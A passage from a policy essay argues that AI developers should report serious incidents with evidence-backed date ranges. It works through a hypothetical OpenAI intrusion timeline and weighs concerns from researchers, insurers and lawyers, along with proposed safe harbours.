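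In the week of its public statement, OpenAI might have reported that the intrusion began no later than 11 July and that it didn't yet know the earliest possible date. By the end of July, it could have moved the latest possible start back to 9 July if the attack on Modal's customer counted as part of the incident. Its finished investigation would have supported 8 July as the start of the July activity, with the events in May listed as a possible earlier start. The press published roughly the same dates in sequence, but as three apparently conflicting accounts, while a regulator's file would have shown why each date changed.

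Companies could abuse the range by making it too wide. "Between April and July" would be accurate for this case but almost useless. The range would also frustrate anyone who needs one date, such as a researcher who calculates average detection times or an insurer whose policy began in June. A company's lawyers may also advise against ever narrowing a range, because a precise date helps a claimant.

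Requiring evidence for each end of the range limits the first problem. OpenAI could not have kept April as the earliest date without explaining how a file in its own internal service might have begun an intrusion into Hugging Face. Researchers can use the latest date in the range, as the codebook behind *Whose Risks Count* does with "no later than" dates, and say that their detection times are minimums. Insurers will still have to argue about the rest of the range, but a single date guessed by the developer would only hide that dispute.

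The lawyers' advice is harder to counter. Hennis quotes a recital in the EU's Code of Practice under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the proposed wording includes the same idea. But such a sentence doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in a report. GovAI goes further by proposing to pilot safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. The protection should cover the revision but not liability for the intrusion, since otherwise a company could escape a claim by correcting a date.
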